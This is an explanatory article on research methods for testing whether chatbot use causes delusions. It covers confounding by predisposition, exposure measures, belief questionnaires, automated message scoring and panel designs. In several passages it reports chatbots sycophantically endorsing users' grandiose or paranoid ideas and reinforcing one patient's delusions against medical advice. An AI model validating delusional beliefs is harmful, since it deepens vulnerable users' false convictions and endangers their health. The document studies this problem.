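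| Starts six or more conversations on a day of use | 9.5% | 18.0% | 2.10 (1.36–3.25) |
| Used a chatbot on the day of the survey | 30.5% | 42.7% | 1.70 (1.25–2.32) |
| Typical session lasts over 30 minutes | 10.4% | 13.3% | 1.32 (0.84–2.08) |
| Sees AI as a therapist | 22.0% | 46.5% | 3.08 (2.24–4.24) |
| Sees AI as a friend | 28.9% | 50.6% | 2.52 (1.85–3.43) |

The paper's abstract lists session length with the other differences, but its confidence interval includes 1, so that difference could easily be due to chance. People at elevated risk returned to the chatbot more often, but their sessions were not clearly longer.

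Buck and Maheux also wrote 16 statements about delusion-like experiences with AI. Between 13.3% and 30.7% of users at elevated risk agreed with each one, compared with 2.8% to 14.7% of users at low risk. For example, 28.2% of users at elevated risk agreed that AI can reveal that they are special, unique or powerful, compared with 8.8% of those at low risk. The odds of agreeing differed most for the statement that AI provides facts about how others are working to harm them (17.0% at elevated risk and 3.1% at low risk, odds ratio 6.32).

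These percentages are not rates of delusion. Respondents agreed most with the statement that AI systems are basically an attempt by powerful people to control the world, which a person could believe for political reasons. Buck and Maheux also warn that their questions about AI may overlap with those about symptoms. Someone who is suspicious of everything will score highly on both questionnaires even if chatbots have had no effect on them.

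Someone who thinks risk leads to use would point out that average distress scores were similar for people who had used AI (13.90) and people who never had (13.05). More distressed people relied on AI more, as one would expect if they were looking for company. Distress also correlated more strongly with using AI for emotional support (0.33) than with using it for learning and exploration (0.14), which fits loneliness or worry better than a search for explanations. Earlier studies had linked psychosis risk to intensive internet use as well, so the pattern may not be specific to chatbots.

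Someone who thinks chatbots do harm would reply that the danger comes from heavy use rather than from trying one a few times. People who used AI several times a day had an average distress score of 21.75, compared with 12.71 for everyone else. Many people at elevated risk also agreed that AI had shown or explained things to them about other people's hidden intentions, which is what a feedback loop would produce. And only 106 people had never used AI, too few to rule out a modest difference between users and non-users.

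The survey can't settle this because it recorded symptoms and use at the same time. Suppose a woman with a score of 30 opens ChatGPT ten times a day. Her answers would be the same whether the suspicion came first, the chatbot came first, or a bad year at college led to both. The odds ratios come from two-by-two tables and aren't adjusted for sleep, loneliness or anything else. Buck and Maheux list all three explanations and say that testing them requires studies that follow people over time.

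### A rising gradient with no effect

A made-up example shows how selection alone can produce a dose-response pattern. Of 100,000 chatbot users, 5,000 (5%) are predisposed to delusions. Each year, 2% of the predisposed users and 0.1% of the others develop a delusion, however much they use the chatbot.

However, predisposed users use the chatbot more. Among them, 30% are light users, 30% moderate and 40% heavy. Among other users, 60% are light, 30% moderate and 10% heavy.

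| Use | Predisposed users | Other users | Expected new delusions | Risk in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 1,500 | 57,000 | 30 + 57 = 87 | 0.15% |
| Moderate | 1,500 | 28,500 | 30 + 28.5 = 58.5 | 0.20% |
| Heavy | 2,000 | 9,500 | 40 + 9.5 = 49.5 | 0.43% |

The risk rises with every step in use, and heavy users are 2.9 times as likely as light users to develop a delusion. This happens only because the groups contain different people. If p is the share of a group that is predisposed, then:

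risk in the group = p × 2% + (1 − p) × 0.1%

That share is 2.6% among light users, 5% among moderate users and 17.4% among heavy users. A researcher who knew who was predisposed could compare heavy and light users within each type, and would find that they had the same risk, 2% among predisposed people and 0.1% among others.

In practice, researchers measure predisposition badly. Suppose a questionnaire flags half of the predisposed users in every group and nobody else. Among unflagged users, the risk is still 0.12% for light users and 0.28% for heavy users, a ratio of about 2.3. A researcher who used this questionnaire to adjust for predisposition would still see an apparent effect of heavy use.

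The size of this false effect depends on the numbers chosen. A yearly risk of 2% is not unreasonably high for people with a strong predisposition. *Influence of cannabis use on incidence of psychosis* reports that 16.2% of 334 people at clinical high risk, who had shown early signs of psychosis in a clinical assessment, developed it during a two-year follow-up. But in the example, predisposed users are four times as likely as others to be heavy users, and Buck and Maheux found a smaller gap. If 22.0% of predisposed users and 9.9% of the others used a chatbot several times a day, as in their two groups, the frequent users' risk would be about 1.6 times that of everyone else.

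Selection can therefore easily explain a modest association, but it can explain a very large one only if predisposed people use chatbots much more than others do or have a very high risk of delusion. Following people over time does not by itself remove the problem, because in the example, use already comes before the delusion.

### Harm to vulnerable people

Even if affected users were predisposed, the chatbot may still have harmed them. An exposure can do most of its harm to vulnerable people, as pollen does to people with asthma.

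Suppose, in the same example, that heavy use doubles predisposed users' yearly risk from 2% to 4% and doesn't affect anyone else's. The 2,000 predisposed heavy users would then have 80 new delusions a year instead of 40. Heavy chatbot use would have made 40 predisposed people ill who would otherwise have stayed well that year. A psychiatrist reading their files could find a family history or an earlier episode in each case and wrongly conclude that the chatbot had made no difference.

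*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) found in clinical records that most of the patients whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use had received psychiatric treatment before, and that the chatbot's most common role was amplifier. We would expect both findings if predisposed people use chatbots more, but also if chatbots mainly harm predisposed people.

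Epidemiologists call a characteristic that changes the size of an exposure's effect an effect modifier. Whether predisposition is one can depend on how researchers measure the effect. If heavy chatbot use doubled everyone's risk of delusions, the risk ratio would be 2 for both predisposed and other users. But doubling a 2% risk adds 20 delusions per 1,000 people, while doubling a 0.1% risk adds one. Heavy use would therefore harm predisposed users far more often, even with the same risk ratio.

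The same trait may also make a person both use chatbots more and be harmed more by them. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* summarises a commentary in which Keshavan and colleagues consider two groups especially vulnerable: socially isolated people and people who tend to dismiss evidence against their beliefs. An isolated person has more reason to talk to a chatbot and fewer friends to question what it tells them.

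Researchers have debated a similar question about cannabis for decades. *The Mental Health Risks of Adolescent Cannabis Use* sets out the main explanations for the association between cannabis use and psychosis: cannabis brings on schizophrenia in vulnerable people, people use it to relieve symptoms they already have, or something else raises the risk of both. *Prospective cohort study of cannabis use, predisposition for psychosis, and psychotic symptoms* (2005) followed 2,437 people, aged 14 to 24 at the start, for four years. According to *Should Burden of Disease Estimates Include Cannabis Use as a Risk Factor*, those who had used more cannabis were more likely to have psychotic symptoms at follow-up, and the link was much stronger in people who had already reported symptoms at the start.

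Other cohort studies found influence in both directions. *Cannabis use predicts future psychotic symptoms, and vice versa* (2005) reports this result from a Dutch study that followed 1,580 children and teenagers for 14 years. *The Behavioral Sequelae of Cannabis Use in Healthy People* describes another cohort in which psychotic symptoms at age 13 predicted later cannabis use, and cannabis use at 16 predicted symptoms at 19. Evidence that symptoms lead to cannabis use therefore does not rule out an effect of use on symptoms.

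However, studies do not always find a link between cannabis use and psychosis, even in vulnerable people. Among the 334 people at clinical high risk, no measure of cannabis use at the start predicted who would develop psychosis. Only about 54 of them did, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. Cannabis is also a drug that acts on the brain, so research on it cannot show that conversation has a similar effect. The research does show that evidence of selection and evidence of harm can exist in the same population, and that separating them statistically requires repeated measurements of the same people.

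There is also a risk of making the selection view impossible to disprove. After someone has become delusional, a doctor can nearly always find something that might have made them vulnerable, such as a bereavement, a stimulant prescription or a few nights of poor sleep. Many people have all of these and stay well, so if any risk factor discovered afterwards counts as a predisposition, no case could be evidence against the selection view. Researchers can avoid this by recording predisposition before heavy use begins, then comparing equally vulnerable people who go on to use chatbots to different degrees.

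## Measuring use and belief across many sessions

To compare equally vulnerable people whose chatbot use differs, researchers have to measure both use and beliefs. People estimate their own chatbot use poorly, and some of the best-known questionnaires about delusional ideas work better for comparing people than for tracking one person from week to week.

### What counts as exposure

Hours of use are the simplest measure of dose, but they leave out much of what could matter. For example, two people who each spend ten hours a week with a chatbot could use it in different ways.

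| | Bookkeeper | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions a week | 40, of 15 minutes each | 2, of 5 hours each |
| Messages sent | 120 | 600 |
| Time of day | Office hours | Midnight to 5 a.m. |
| Topic | Tax rules and spreadsheets | Hidden signals that only he can read |
| Replies that endorse a far-fetched idea | None | 70% |
| Memory between sessions | Off | On |
| Model | A recent one | An older, more sycophantic one |

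A study that recorded only hours of chatbot use would treat the student and the bookkeeper as equally exposed. If use like the student's raised the risk of delusions and use like the bookkeeper's did not, the study's average effect would be too low for the student and too high for the bookkeeper.

The best measure depends on the mechanism a researcher suspects. If chatbots do harm by keeping people up, the most important measures are hours of use at night and the length of the longest session. A researcher who suspects that the harm comes from confirming odd ideas needs the topic and the share of replies that validate the user. It would also help to know whether the chatbot's memory was on.

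*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), a four-week trial, measured use in minutes a day rather than messages because people exchange messages at different rates in voice and in text. Its participants averaged 5.32 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 27.65. Eugene Torres's reported 16 hours a day was about 35 times the heaviest user's average.

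Frequency of chatbot use may be a better indicator of dependence than session length. Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, surveyed 290 young adults, 74 of whom agreed that they were dependent on AI chatbots. These 74 typically used chatbots several times a day, while the others used them several times a week. The dependent group's use had also grown more over time. As in Buck and Maheux's survey, session length did not clearly differ between the groups.

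To count sessions, a researcher has to decide where each one ends. Chatbot logs are divided into conversations, but a user can have several conversations in one sitting or return to the same one for weeks. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) covers 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 people whose chatbot use had harmed them psychologically, according to the users or their families. The average conversation had 82 messages but the median had only 14, so a minority of very long conversations account for much of the total. To study sittings instead, a researcher has to reconstruct them from message timestamps, for example by starting a new session after every 30-minute gap.

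Validation is harder to measure than time because someone has to define it. Moore and colleagues count six kinds of chatbot message as sycophantic, including those that attach grand significance to the user or their ideas (37.5% of chatbot messages) and those that summarise what the user has just said (36.3%). A summary can be neutral, so counting summaries may overstate how often the chatbot agreed. The paper also gives the share of sycophantic messages as more than 80% in one passage and more than 70% in another.

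The model version matters because different models can reply differently to the same message. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) sent each of fifteen models the same 30 scripted messages, one a day, from an imaginary user who is stressed, isolated and short of sleep, and gradually becomes psychotic. Because the user's side never changed, any consistent difference in the replies came from the models. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, ended the conversation on day 30 instead of answering. A real user's exposure can therefore change suddenly when a company replaces a model, even if their habits don't.

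### Self-reports, screen-time logs and donated histories

Most surveys measure technology use by asking people how much they use it. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) combined 44 studies that compared such answers with logs of phone, social media and other digital use. The correlation between reported and logged use was 0.38 (95% confidence interval 0.33 to 0.42), so differences in logged use account for only about 14% (0.38 squared) of the variation in what people report.

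Average self-reports were no more accurate, falling within 5% of the average logged figure in only 3 of 49 comparisons. The other 46 were evenly split between overestimates and underestimates, so researchers cannot correct self-reports by subtracting a fixed amount. Questionnaires about "problematic use" correlated even less with logs (0.25), which makes them a poor measure of dose. They may not capture dependence well either, since users who described themselves as dependent in Milton and colleagues' survey mostly disagreed with the statements on existing dependence scales.

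Self-reported use can differ widely from logged use. In *Systematic Bias in Self-Reported Social Media Use*, 319 students reported an average of 146 minutes of social media a day but logged 102. In *Likes and impulsivity*, people could answer with a range, such as 1.5 to 2 hours a day, but only 12% chose a range that contained their logged screen time. Shorter recall periods may help. In *Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity*, 495 adolescents gave reasonably accurate averages for social media use just after three weeks of logging, but their estimates for the past year differed from the logs.

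People misjudge their AI use too. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants predicted they would use AI for 33% of a set of tasks, but the actual rate was 47%. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) asked 52 people which role, such as making a decision for them or suggesting options, they most often gave a chatbot on personal questions. Only 12 named the role most common in their own chat histories. Participants tended to overlook how often they had asked the chatbot to interpret, judge or decide for them, the kind of use that matters most for false beliefs. Some of the mismatch may be due to the language model sorting their messages wrongly, or to people reading the role descriptions differently.

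Screen-time logs record how long and at what time of day people use a device, without relying on their memory. They do not record what anyone wrote, and a phone's log leaves out conversations on a laptop. Parry and colleagues also warn that some tools count apps running in the background as active use.

For *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025), 36 undergraduates donated full exports of their accounts, which included the text of each message, the reply and a timestamp. The students averaged 45 sessions of 13.2 minutes, with a standard deviation of 66 sessions, so a few heavy users probably pulled up the average. The exports had no field for the model version or the memory setting. In another study, Moore and colleagues could not identify the model for nine of their 19 participants.

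Chat histories also show how a person's use changes over time. Participants in the *LLMs as Oracles* study sent about twice as many messages each year as they had the year before (rate ratio 2.02, 95% confidence interval 1.61 to 2.54), so a single measurement of use at the start of a two-year study would soon be out of date.

The main weakness of donated histories is that few people donate them. Of 932 people who began the *LLMs as Oracles* survey, 139 were eligible and 52 finished. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) drew on an earlier study in which 767 of 2,884 eligible ChatGPT users had donated their histories. When the researchers went back to those 767 people some months later, they could use the histories of only 425. People who have become suspicious of technology companies are presumably among the least likely to return.

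Donors can differ from other users in ways relevant to false beliefs. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), the 237 Character.AI users who donated their logs had used chatbots for longer, disclosed more about themselves and had lower well-being than those who did not donate. The paper's text describes donors as more intensive users, but its regression table shows the opposite. The researchers used a Heckman selection model, which estimates each person's chance of donating and corrects the results accordingly. This works only if the model includes the factors that led people to donate.

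A chatbot company already has its users' conversation logs, so users don't need to donate them. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), researchers linked users' survey answers to their accounts and ran automated classifiers on the same users' conversations. Users still chose whether to answer the survey.

Some evidence comes from people who believe a chatbot harmed them or someone close to them. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 185 such reports, but only 64 included how long the person had used a chatbot. Such a collection can describe what happened to people, but it provides little information about how much they used chatbots.

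### Questionnaires and interviews about belief

The Peters Delusions Inventory (PDI-21) has 21 yes-or-no questions about delusion-like ideas, such as whether things on television seem written especially for you. For every "yes", the person rates their distress, preoccupation and conviction from 1 to 5. According to *Conspiracy theory and cognitive style*, the inventory's themes include grandiosity, and a conviction rating of 5 means the person believes the idea is absolutely true. These ratings cover most aspects of escalation, but not the belief's influence on behaviour.

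One drawback of using the inventory to track change over weeks is that its questions ask whether someone "ever" feels a certain way. A person who said yes in January should still say yes in March, even if the feeling has gone. A researcher can fix this by asking about the past week instead.

The other drawback is that the scores combine conviction across beliefs. Suppose a woman endorses one idea in January with a conviction of 5. In March she is just as convinced of it but also endorses three new ideas, each with a conviction of 2. Her total conviction score rises from 5 to 11, while her average falls from 5 to 2.75. *Jumping to Conclusions Style along the Continuum of Delusions* reports both kinds of score for this reason, but a researcher would have to follow each belief separately to see that her original one has not changed.

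Random fluctuation also limits what the inventory can detect. *Postdiction in Visual Awareness and Intrinsic Religiosity* gives a correlation of 0.82 between people's scores on two occasions. If all of the mismatch is error, the standard error of one person's change in score is:

√(2 × (1 − 0.82)) = 0.6 standard deviations

One person's score would have to change by about 1.2 standard deviations (1.96 × 0.6) before chance became an unlikely explanation. The error in the average change for a group of 100 people is ten times smaller, so the inventory can detect a modest average rise in a large group but not a modest rise in one user.

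The PQ-B, the questionnaire in Buck and Maheux's survey, asks about the past month, so researchers can repeat it monthly. Scoring it by distress makes sense for most symptoms, and *The neurobiology of schizotypy* notes that distress, more than the number of odd beliefs, separates clinical delusions from harmless ideas. But a user who believes they are about to transform physics may be delighted, so their distress score can stay low even as they become much more convinced. This is a serious gap because 58 of the 102 people with delusions in *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* had grandiose ones.

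The delusions part of the Psychotic Symptom Rating Scales (PSYRATS) is better for measuring escalation. In *Relating latent factors of reasoning, affect, and cognition to the delusional experience*, participants first summed up their main delusional belief in a sentence, such as "my neighbor is monitoring me through cameras in my home". They then answered six questions about that belief, each scored from 0 to 4, covering preoccupation, distress, conviction and disruption to their lives. Repeating the questions every week with the same sentence would show whether that belief was growing stronger. The scale rates a belief the person already holds, so it is little use for detecting a first delusion in a healthy person.

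Clinicians can also rate patients after an interview. The Positive and Negative Syndrome Scale (PANSS) has separate items for delusions and grandiosity, each scored from 1 to 7. An interviewer may recognise a delusion that the patient considers a plain fact. These ratings can show a relapse or a marked worsening within weeks. However, they would miss small shifts in conviction, and most people in a general sample would score 1 every time. Patients can also hide their beliefs, as the Danish student said he did to leave hospital.

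### When the discovery is real

Scoring grandiosity items relies on the assumption that a belief in one's own exceptional importance is probably false. People now make real discoveries with AI, so the assumption sometimes fails. For example, a retired engineer might spend three months with a chatbot and find a counterexample to a published conjecture, which mathematicians confirm. She might then say yes when asked whether she feels destined to be someone important, and report high conviction, high preoccupation and little distress. A user with a worthless proof and a grandiose delusion could give the same answers.

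These mistakes are more likely among heavy users, since people who spend months on research with AI have more chances to discover something. A study that didn't account for this could find more "grandiosity" in heavy users even if chatbots made nobody delusional.

Researchers can reduce the problem by writing down the claim and having an expert check it without knowing who made it or how much they used a chatbot. A computer can check some proofs. If the claim is wrong, the user's reaction to the correction is also informative. A correct discovery does not rule out a delusion, since the person who made it could still come to believe that governments are hunting them for it.

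### Automatic scoring of messages

Chat logs allow a measurement at every message, compared with a few a year from questionnaires. No team can read hundreds of thousands of messages closely, so researchers use a language model to classify them. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) gave a model each message from 19 users' logs, along with the three messages before it, to classify whether the message endorsed a delusion, defined as apparent belief in something impossible or highly implausible. Jokes, fiction and hypothetical statements do not count.

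They compared the model's labels with the majority view of three human raters. For user messages, precision was 0.67, which means that the raters agreed with 67% of the model's flags. Recall was 0.80, so the model found 80% of the messages that the raters considered delusional. It flagged 15.3% of user messages overall. If its accuracy in the validation set carries over to the full logs, 1,000 user messages divide up like this:

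| | Delusional according to raters | Not delusional according to raters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 103 | 50 | 153 |
| Not flagged | 26 | 821 | 847 |

A third of the messages flagged as delusional are not delusional, but missed delusional messages partly offset this error. After correcting for both, the share of delusional messages is about 13%.

The raters are themselves an imperfect standard. Their agreement on user messages, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.53, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the model's apparent errors are therefore on messages that people would also disagree about.

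The figure of 26 missed messages depends heavily on how researchers choose the validation set. For each of their 28 codes, Moore and colleagues checked ten messages that the model had flagged and ten random ones. This sample has a larger share of flagged messages than the full logs, so it overstates recall. If a validation set were half flagged and half unflagged, with the same precision and recall, about 17 of every 100 unflagged messages would be misses. At that rate, the 847 unflagged messages in the table would include about 140 misses instead of 26.

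Accuracy also varies by topic. When Moore and colleagues read every message that their model had flagged for suicidal thoughts, they confirmed 69 of 81. For violent thoughts, they confirmed only 82 of 133. They also had to revise their instructions repeatedly to help the model distinguish role-play from sincere statements.

If the error rate stays constant, a rise in flagged messages still indicates that a user is writing about the belief more, but a user who moves from sincere discussion into role-play could produce the same rise. As Mehta and colleagues point out, the labels describe what a message contains and do not measure conviction or distress. A person may even mention a belief less often once they take it for granted.

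### DelusionScore

Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychosis*, use a graded measure called the DelusionScore. To build it, they took 1,500 Reddit posts from forums about experiences such as paranoia, hearing voices and feeling unreal, and 1,500 from forums about subjects such as engineering and cooking. They used software to turn each post into 384 numbers that represent its meaning, then trained a logistic regression to tell the two groups apart. A text's DelusionScore is the regression's estimate of the probability, between 0 and 1, that the text belongs with the first group.

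The classifier reached a balanced accuracy of 0.93 on posts not used in training, but that figure measures how well it identifies the source forum. When two people judged for themselves which of 100 posts were delusion-related, they agreed with the forum labels 80% of the time. The score matched human ratings of conversations on a five-point scale 76% of the time.

The choice of forums raises doubts about what the score measures. Feeling that the world is unreal is a common symptom of depersonalisation, and people who have it usually know the feeling is misleading, so a post describing it could score highly without containing a delusion. A calm, technical message about a faster-than-light engine might score low because it resembles an engineering post, although it could be part of a grandiose delusion.

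Shimgekar and colleagues used the score to track simulated users over 34-turn conversations. To create each one, they gave GPT-5-nano five posts by a real Reddit user and told it to write like that person. Some simulated users were based on the 1,166 people who posted often in the psychosis-related forums, and others on a comparison group with similar writing habits. Each simulated user talked to GPT-5, a Llama model or a Qwen model.

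| Chatbot | Change in score per turn, psychosis-related forums | Change in score per turn, other forums |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +0.021 | −0.013 |
| Llama | +0.018 | −0.014 |
| Qwen | +0.020 | −0.012 |

The score cannot have risen steadily at these slopes throughout the conversation. At 0.021 per turn, it would have climbed by about 0.7 in total and, with an average of 0.75, ended above the maximum of 1.

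Both groups talked to chatbots, so the difference between them does not show what the chatbots contributed. GPT-5-nano may simply have exaggerated the style of the posts it was imitating. In a more informative test, the researchers gave the chatbot the user's current score before each reply, and the scores of simulated users from the psychosis-related forums fell instead of rising. The replies therefore affected what the simulated users wrote next. But the same score both guided the chatbot and measured the result, so the chatbot could have lowered it partly by steering the conversation towards ordinary topics. Still, human readers' judgements of whether delusion-related language was falling matched the experimental condition in 88 of 100 conversations.

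### Random error and shared error

Random error in a measurement usually makes a real link look weaker. Suppose that the true correlation between chatbot use and conviction is 0.40. A researcher measures use by self-report, which correlates 0.38 with actual use, and measures belief with a questionnaire whose reliability is 0.82. If the errors are unrelated to each other and to everything else, the researcher should expect to find:

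0.40 × 0.38 × √0.82 ≈ 0.14

With these measures, the study would need about 410 people for an 80% chance of detecting the link, compared with about 47 if the measures were perfect. A small survey that finds no link between reported use and delusional ideas is therefore weak evidence that there is none. Random error in measuring a confounder can instead leave a false link in place after adjustment, as the example of the incomplete predisposition questionnaire showed.

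Measurement error that affects both exposure and outcome can create a false correlation. Suppose that use and belief are unrelated, but 20% of the variation in each questionnaire score comes from the same source, such as a tendency to give high answers when feeling down. The two scores will then correlate at 0.20.

Research on phones gives reason to worry that errors in self-reported use are not random. According to *Problematic Smartphone Usage in Singaporean University Students*, people who are more depressed or lonely misreport their media use more. *Stress and Mood Associations With Smartphone Use in University Students* notes that studies linking heavy screen time to poor well-being typically rely on self-reports, while studies that use device logs tend to find little or no correlation. Random error alone would make the correlation weaker in the self-report studies.

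Chat logs avoid errors of memory but can introduce another error shared by the measures of exposure and outcome. A researcher might define exposure as the share of chatbot messages that endorse delusions and the outcome as the share of user messages that do, then use the same language model to label both. Even if none of the users is delusional, some may be writing a novel about a prophet with their chatbot, and the model may mistake the novel for sincere belief. If it flags 30% of the messages on both sides of those conversations, compared with 5% in everyone else's, the results would wrongly suggest that users whose chatbots endorse delusions six times as often also endorse them six times as often themselves.

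Letting the labeling model read earlier messages for context can add to the problem. If a user writes "Yes, exactly, go on" after a delusional reply from the chatbot, the model may flag the user's message because of what the chatbot wrote. Counting flagged messages also makes heavier users appear far more delusional, because they collect more false flags. In the worked example above, the model wrongly flagged 50 of 871 harmless messages, or 5.7%. At that rate, a user who never wrote anything delusional would collect about 11 false flags in 200 messages and 570 in 10,000.

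Using shares instead of counts removes the effect of volume, but not the mistakes about fiction. Avoiding those requires measuring the outcome outside the transcripts. A clinician who has not seen the transcripts could interview users every few weeks about what they believe, while a separate team without access to the interviews scores the chatbot's replies.

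## Designs that test which came first

Heavy chatbot use should come before the symptoms if it causes false beliefs, and after them if early illness is the cause. A one-off survey can't show which came first. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* surveyed 20,847 people and found that daily users had 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression, but the chatbot use could have led to the depression or the depression to the use. To establish the order, researchers have to measure the same people repeatedly and allow for illnesses that began before anyone noticed them.

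### Allowing for an illness that came first

The simplest control is to measure belief at the start of a study (the baseline) and compare people who started with the same score. *Balancing promise and concern in AI therapy* criticises the use of this method in a four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI, which related participants' daily use to their final loneliness, adjusting for their initial loneliness. In its hypothetical example, a participant called Jonny starts with the highest possible loneliness score, 32, and improves to 22. He would probably still be lonelier than most participants at the end. If lonely people also use the chatbot more, use could look harmful even though Jonny got better.

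The example is less damaging than it seems, because the adjustment compares Jonny with people who started out about as lonely as he did. But this works fully only if the baseline score has no random error. The commentary suggests analysing each person's change in score instead, but that is also biased, because people who score unusually high one day tend to score lower the next time, whatever they do in between.

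A stricter design excludes everyone who already has symptoms, so any delusion recorded later is at least new to the study. Excluding the elevated-risk group would have removed 28% of Buck and Maheux's sample. These may be the people chatbots harm most, and a study without them could test whether chatbots bring on first symptoms but not whether they worsen existing ones. Exclusion also misses people who hide their symptoms or whose prodrome is too mild for the questionnaire to detect.

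A lag window deals with the prodrome more directly. The researcher ignores all chatbot use in a fixed period before the illness was recorded, because the illness may already have been affecting behaviour. For example, a woman might become suspicious in January, talk to a chatbot every night from March onwards and receive a diagnosis in September. She counts as a heavy user who became ill if there is no lag window, but as a light user if the window is twelve months, because only her use before the previous September counts.

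The window can also exclude the exposure that caused the harm. The Danish student's use rose about three months before his admission, so a twelve-month window would leave out all of his heavy use. In *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use*, 64 reports gave a length of use. The median was 12 months, and a quarter of those people had used a chatbot for five months or less. Some delusions develop even faster. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who came to an emergency department after his behaviour had been escalating for one week.

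Researchers can repeat the analysis with windows of, say, one, three, six and twelve months. If heavy use still predicts delusions with the twelve-month window, a prodrome of a few months can't explain the link. If the link fades as the window gets longer, the result is ambiguous, because early illness and a chatbot that harms people within weeks would both produce that pattern.

Researchers can also adjust for risk measured before a person first used a chatbot. This is getting harder, since 89% of the young adults in Buck and Maheux's survey had already used generative AI, and a questionnaire given to them now could pick up effects of that use. Family history and answers given before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 avoid this problem. If a long-running study measured teenagers' psychotic experiences in 2021, researchers could ask the same people about their chatbot use today and compare heavy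 and light users who had similar scores in 2021. An incomplete measure of predisposition would still leave some false effect, as in the earlier selection example.

### Negative controls

Adjustment works only for differences that researchers have recorded. A negative control can reveal whether important differences went unrecorded. One kind is an outcome that chatbots cannot affect but the suspected confounders can. The safest choice is a person's beliefs before they first used a chatbot. Suppose people who later became heavy users already had a larger number of odd beliefs in 2021 than people who became light users. If that difference persists after researchers adjust for everything else on record, the adjustment has not made the groups comparable.

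Other outcomes need more care because chatbot use may affect them indirectly. Tired or distracted people have more traffic accidents, for example, and using a chatbot until 5 a.m. could well contribute to an accident the next day. A higher accident rate among heavy users would then be partly an effect of the chatbot, and the researcher would wrongly attribute it all to confounding.

The other kind of negative control is an exposure that attracts similar people but lacks the suspected cause. Watching films alone at night might attract people who are lonely or can't sleep, but a film doesn't reply to the viewer's theories. If late-night viewing predicted new delusions as strongly as late-night chatbot use did, the chatbot's replies would probably not be the cause. Lost sleep could still be the cause, because both activities keep people awake.

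### Cross-lagged panel models

A panel study questions the same people in several rounds, called waves. A cross-lagged panel model uses the answers to estimate both directions of influence together:

belief now = α × belief at the last wave + γ × use at the last wave + error

use now = δ × use at the last wave + β × belief at the last wave + error

The coefficients α and δ measure how far belief and use carry over from one wave to the next. If chatbots strengthen beliefs, γ should be positive, and if early illness drives use, β should be positive. If belief and use each increase the other, both coefficients should be positive.

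The ordinary version of this model does not fully separate lasting differences between people from changes over time. Some people are more suspicious than average all their lives, and they may also spend more time with chatbots at every wave. Since α captures only part of this difference, some of it can end up in γ. Use may then appear to raise belief when nobody's belief has changed.

Hamaker and colleagues developed the random-intercept cross-lagged panel model to deal with this. As *Stability and Change in Wellbeing Throughout Adolescence* explains, it splits each score into a part that stays the same for that person and a deviation that belongs to one wave. Leaving aside changes that affect everyone at once, each person's scores at wave t are:

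use(t) = usual use + u(t)

belief(t) = usual belief + b(t)

The model then relates only the deviations:

b(t) = α × b(t − 1) + γ × u(t − 1) + error

u(t) = δ × u(t − 1) + β × b(t − 1) + error

γ now measures the within-person association between using a chatbot more than usual and holding a stronger belief than usual at the next wave.

The two kinds of comparison can produce opposite results. In this invented example, a programmer and a carer each hold one false belief and rate their conviction from 0 to 100.

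| | Wave 1 | Wave 2 | Wave 3 | Wave 4 | Usual level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer: hours of use a day | 7 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Programmer: conviction | 16 | 24 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Carer: hours of use a day | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Carer: conviction | 64 | 56 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The programmer uses the chatbot four more hours a day than the carer but is 40 points less convinced. Between these two people, each extra hour of daily use goes with 10 points less conviction, so the chatbot seems harmless or even helpful.

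Within each person, the relationship runs the other way. The programmer used the chatbot for an hour more than usual at wave 1, and their conviction was 4 points above its usual level at wave 2. The carer used it for an hour less than usual at wave 1, and their conviction was 4 points below its usual level at wave 2. When a person's use was at its usual level, so was their conviction at the next wave. These numbers fit γ = 4 and α = 0 exactly. They show no reverse effect, since the unusual convictions at wave 2 were followed by usual levels of use at wave 3.

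The opposite can also happen in real data, with heavy users more convinced than light users but nobody's conviction rising after heavier use. *Dynamic development of psychological resources among parents and primary caregivers* gives an idea of how much the choice of model matters, because it fitted an ordinary cross-lagged model and a random-intercept version to the same data on resilience and personal growth. The cross-lagged coefficients were 0.14 to 0.18 in the ordinary model and 0.07 to 0.11 in the random-intercept version, where two of the four were no longer statistically significant. By the benchmarks in *The valence of client and therapist language reflects symptom changes* (0.03 is small, 0.07 medium and 0.12 large), most of these effects shrank from large to medium.

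### Causes that change between waves

The random intercept accounts for a person's genes, childhood and lasting temperament, as long as their influence stays constant, but not for things that change during the study. Suppose a man loses his job between two waves, sleeps badly, talks to a chatbot all night and becomes convinced that his former employer is following him. His chatbot use and his belief both rise above their usual levels. If his use rises one wave before his belief does, the model's estimate of the chatbot's effect will include a change that the job loss may have caused.

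Mania is a particular problem because it can raise both use and conviction within days. A drug triggered a manic episode in Shah and Morrin's patient. The chatbot may have made him worse, since it seemed to reinforce his delusions and contradicted medical advice, but a questionnaire that covered only chatbots and beliefs would have missed the drug. Stimulant prescriptions can also change between waves, as they did for the woman who believed that her brother had left an AI version of himself.

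Researchers can ask about sleep, drugs, mood and work at every wave and add the answers to the model, but this takes a lot of data. In *The relationships between social internet use, social contact, and loneliness*, a study of older adults, the random-intercept model failed to reach a solution when the researchers included health, working hours and whether people had a partner as variables that changed over time, so they had to use the values from the first wave.

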